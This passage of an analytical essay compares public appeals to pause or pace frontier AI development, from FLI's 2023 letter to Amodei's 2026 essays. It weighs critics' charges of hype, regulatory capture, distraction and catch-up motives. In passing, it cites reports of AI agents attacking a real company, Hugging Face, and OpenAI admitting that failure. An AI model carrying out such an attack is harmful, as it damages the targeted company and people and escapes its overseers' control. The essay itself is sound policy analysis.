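Other critics thought Amodei had not gone far enough. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction, but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international slowdown. He took Amodei's reasons seriously but disagreed with him about the size of the danger.

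### The appeals compared

| Appeal | Threshold tied to a rival | Fixed duration | Signers with commercial stakes | Cost accepted by signers | Main charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's letter, March 2023 | Yes, GPT-4 | At least six months | A few, mostly behind OpenAI | None | Hype, distraction, catching up |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No | No | Heads of the leading laboratories, among many academics | None | Marketing, then regulatory capture |
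| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | No | No, two conditions | Few | None | Little about commercial motives |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No | No | Nearly all | None | Profit motive |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | No | No | Its author and best-known supporters | Outside evaluators, later a six-week delay | Regulatory capture, cartel, marketing, distraction |

The catch-up charge disappeared from the prominent criticism, as one would expect if the GPT-4 threshold had encouraged it. But the table cannot show that the threshold was the cause, because the signatories and the critics changed as well. In 2023 many of the critics were academics worried about workers and minorities, while in 2026 the loudest were allies of an administration that opposed regulation. By 2026 the public had also used far stronger systems and read about AI agents attacking a real company, so even a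 word-for-word copy of the 2023 letter would have been received differently. There are also only four cases, and they aren't independent, since Amodei signed two of the appeals and wrote a third.

The hype charge lasted longer than the catch-up charge, but its content changed. In March 2023 the critics said that the models could not do what FLI feared. Shortly before Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that laboratories were stressing security because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. His accusation about salesmanship could be true even if the danger were real. In May 2025 Sacks said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm. By September 2026 he wrote that he didn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories, and that he would support them if they found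 it frightening enough to slow down.

Events had made it harder to call the warnings empty. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that the political left had stopped believing that AI risk was a "fake marketing tactic made up by the companies". The attack on Hugging Face was better evidence than an exam score, because OpenAI was admitting to a failure that others had investigated. The claim that AI will soon automate AI research is more open to the old objection. "Pacing the Frontier" supports it by citing what the leading companies believe, and those companies are selling shares on the basis of that claim.

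The complaint about distraction also persisted, and the missing threshold and time limit had no bearing on it. TechRadar's writer argued that the more Silicon Valley talks about superintelligence destroying humanity, the easier it becomes to overlook the duller ways AI already hurts people.

### From catching up to keeping others out

When leading AI developers sign an appeal, critics seem to accuse them of wanting favourable regulation instead of wanting to catch up. Developers who are behind can gain from a pause, and those ahead can gain from costly rules, so critics can find a possible benefit for any signer. A possible benefit is therefore weak evidence of a motive, and the details of what the signer asks for matter more.

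If a law made every developer of frontier models spend $50 million a year on tests and audits, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and a start-up with $200 million would spend 25%. The American Conservative's argument relies on this mechanism, which is real. But a start-up able to train a frontier model has usually raised billions from investors. Diario TI says Amodei's proposal would apply only to frontier companies, so other start-ups would pay nothing. Le Pogam replied that such a rule lets the incumbents keep newcomers out. He would be right about a company about to join the leaders, but not about most start-ups, including his own.

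Other terms of the proposal don't fit well with the charge of regulatory capture. Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability, but in the second essay Amodei wrote that regulation should not exempt them from liability. He also wanted federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, which would be odd if he were trying to prevent state regulation.

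A company's private requests to lawmakers are better evidence of its motives than its chief executive's published writing. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz described it as similar to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker, and he thought Anthropic's first explanations were worse than none. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals with paperwork would be unlikely to ask for the weaker bill. The draft fits better with Ramos's suspicion that Anthropic wanted rules but preferred to choose them itself.
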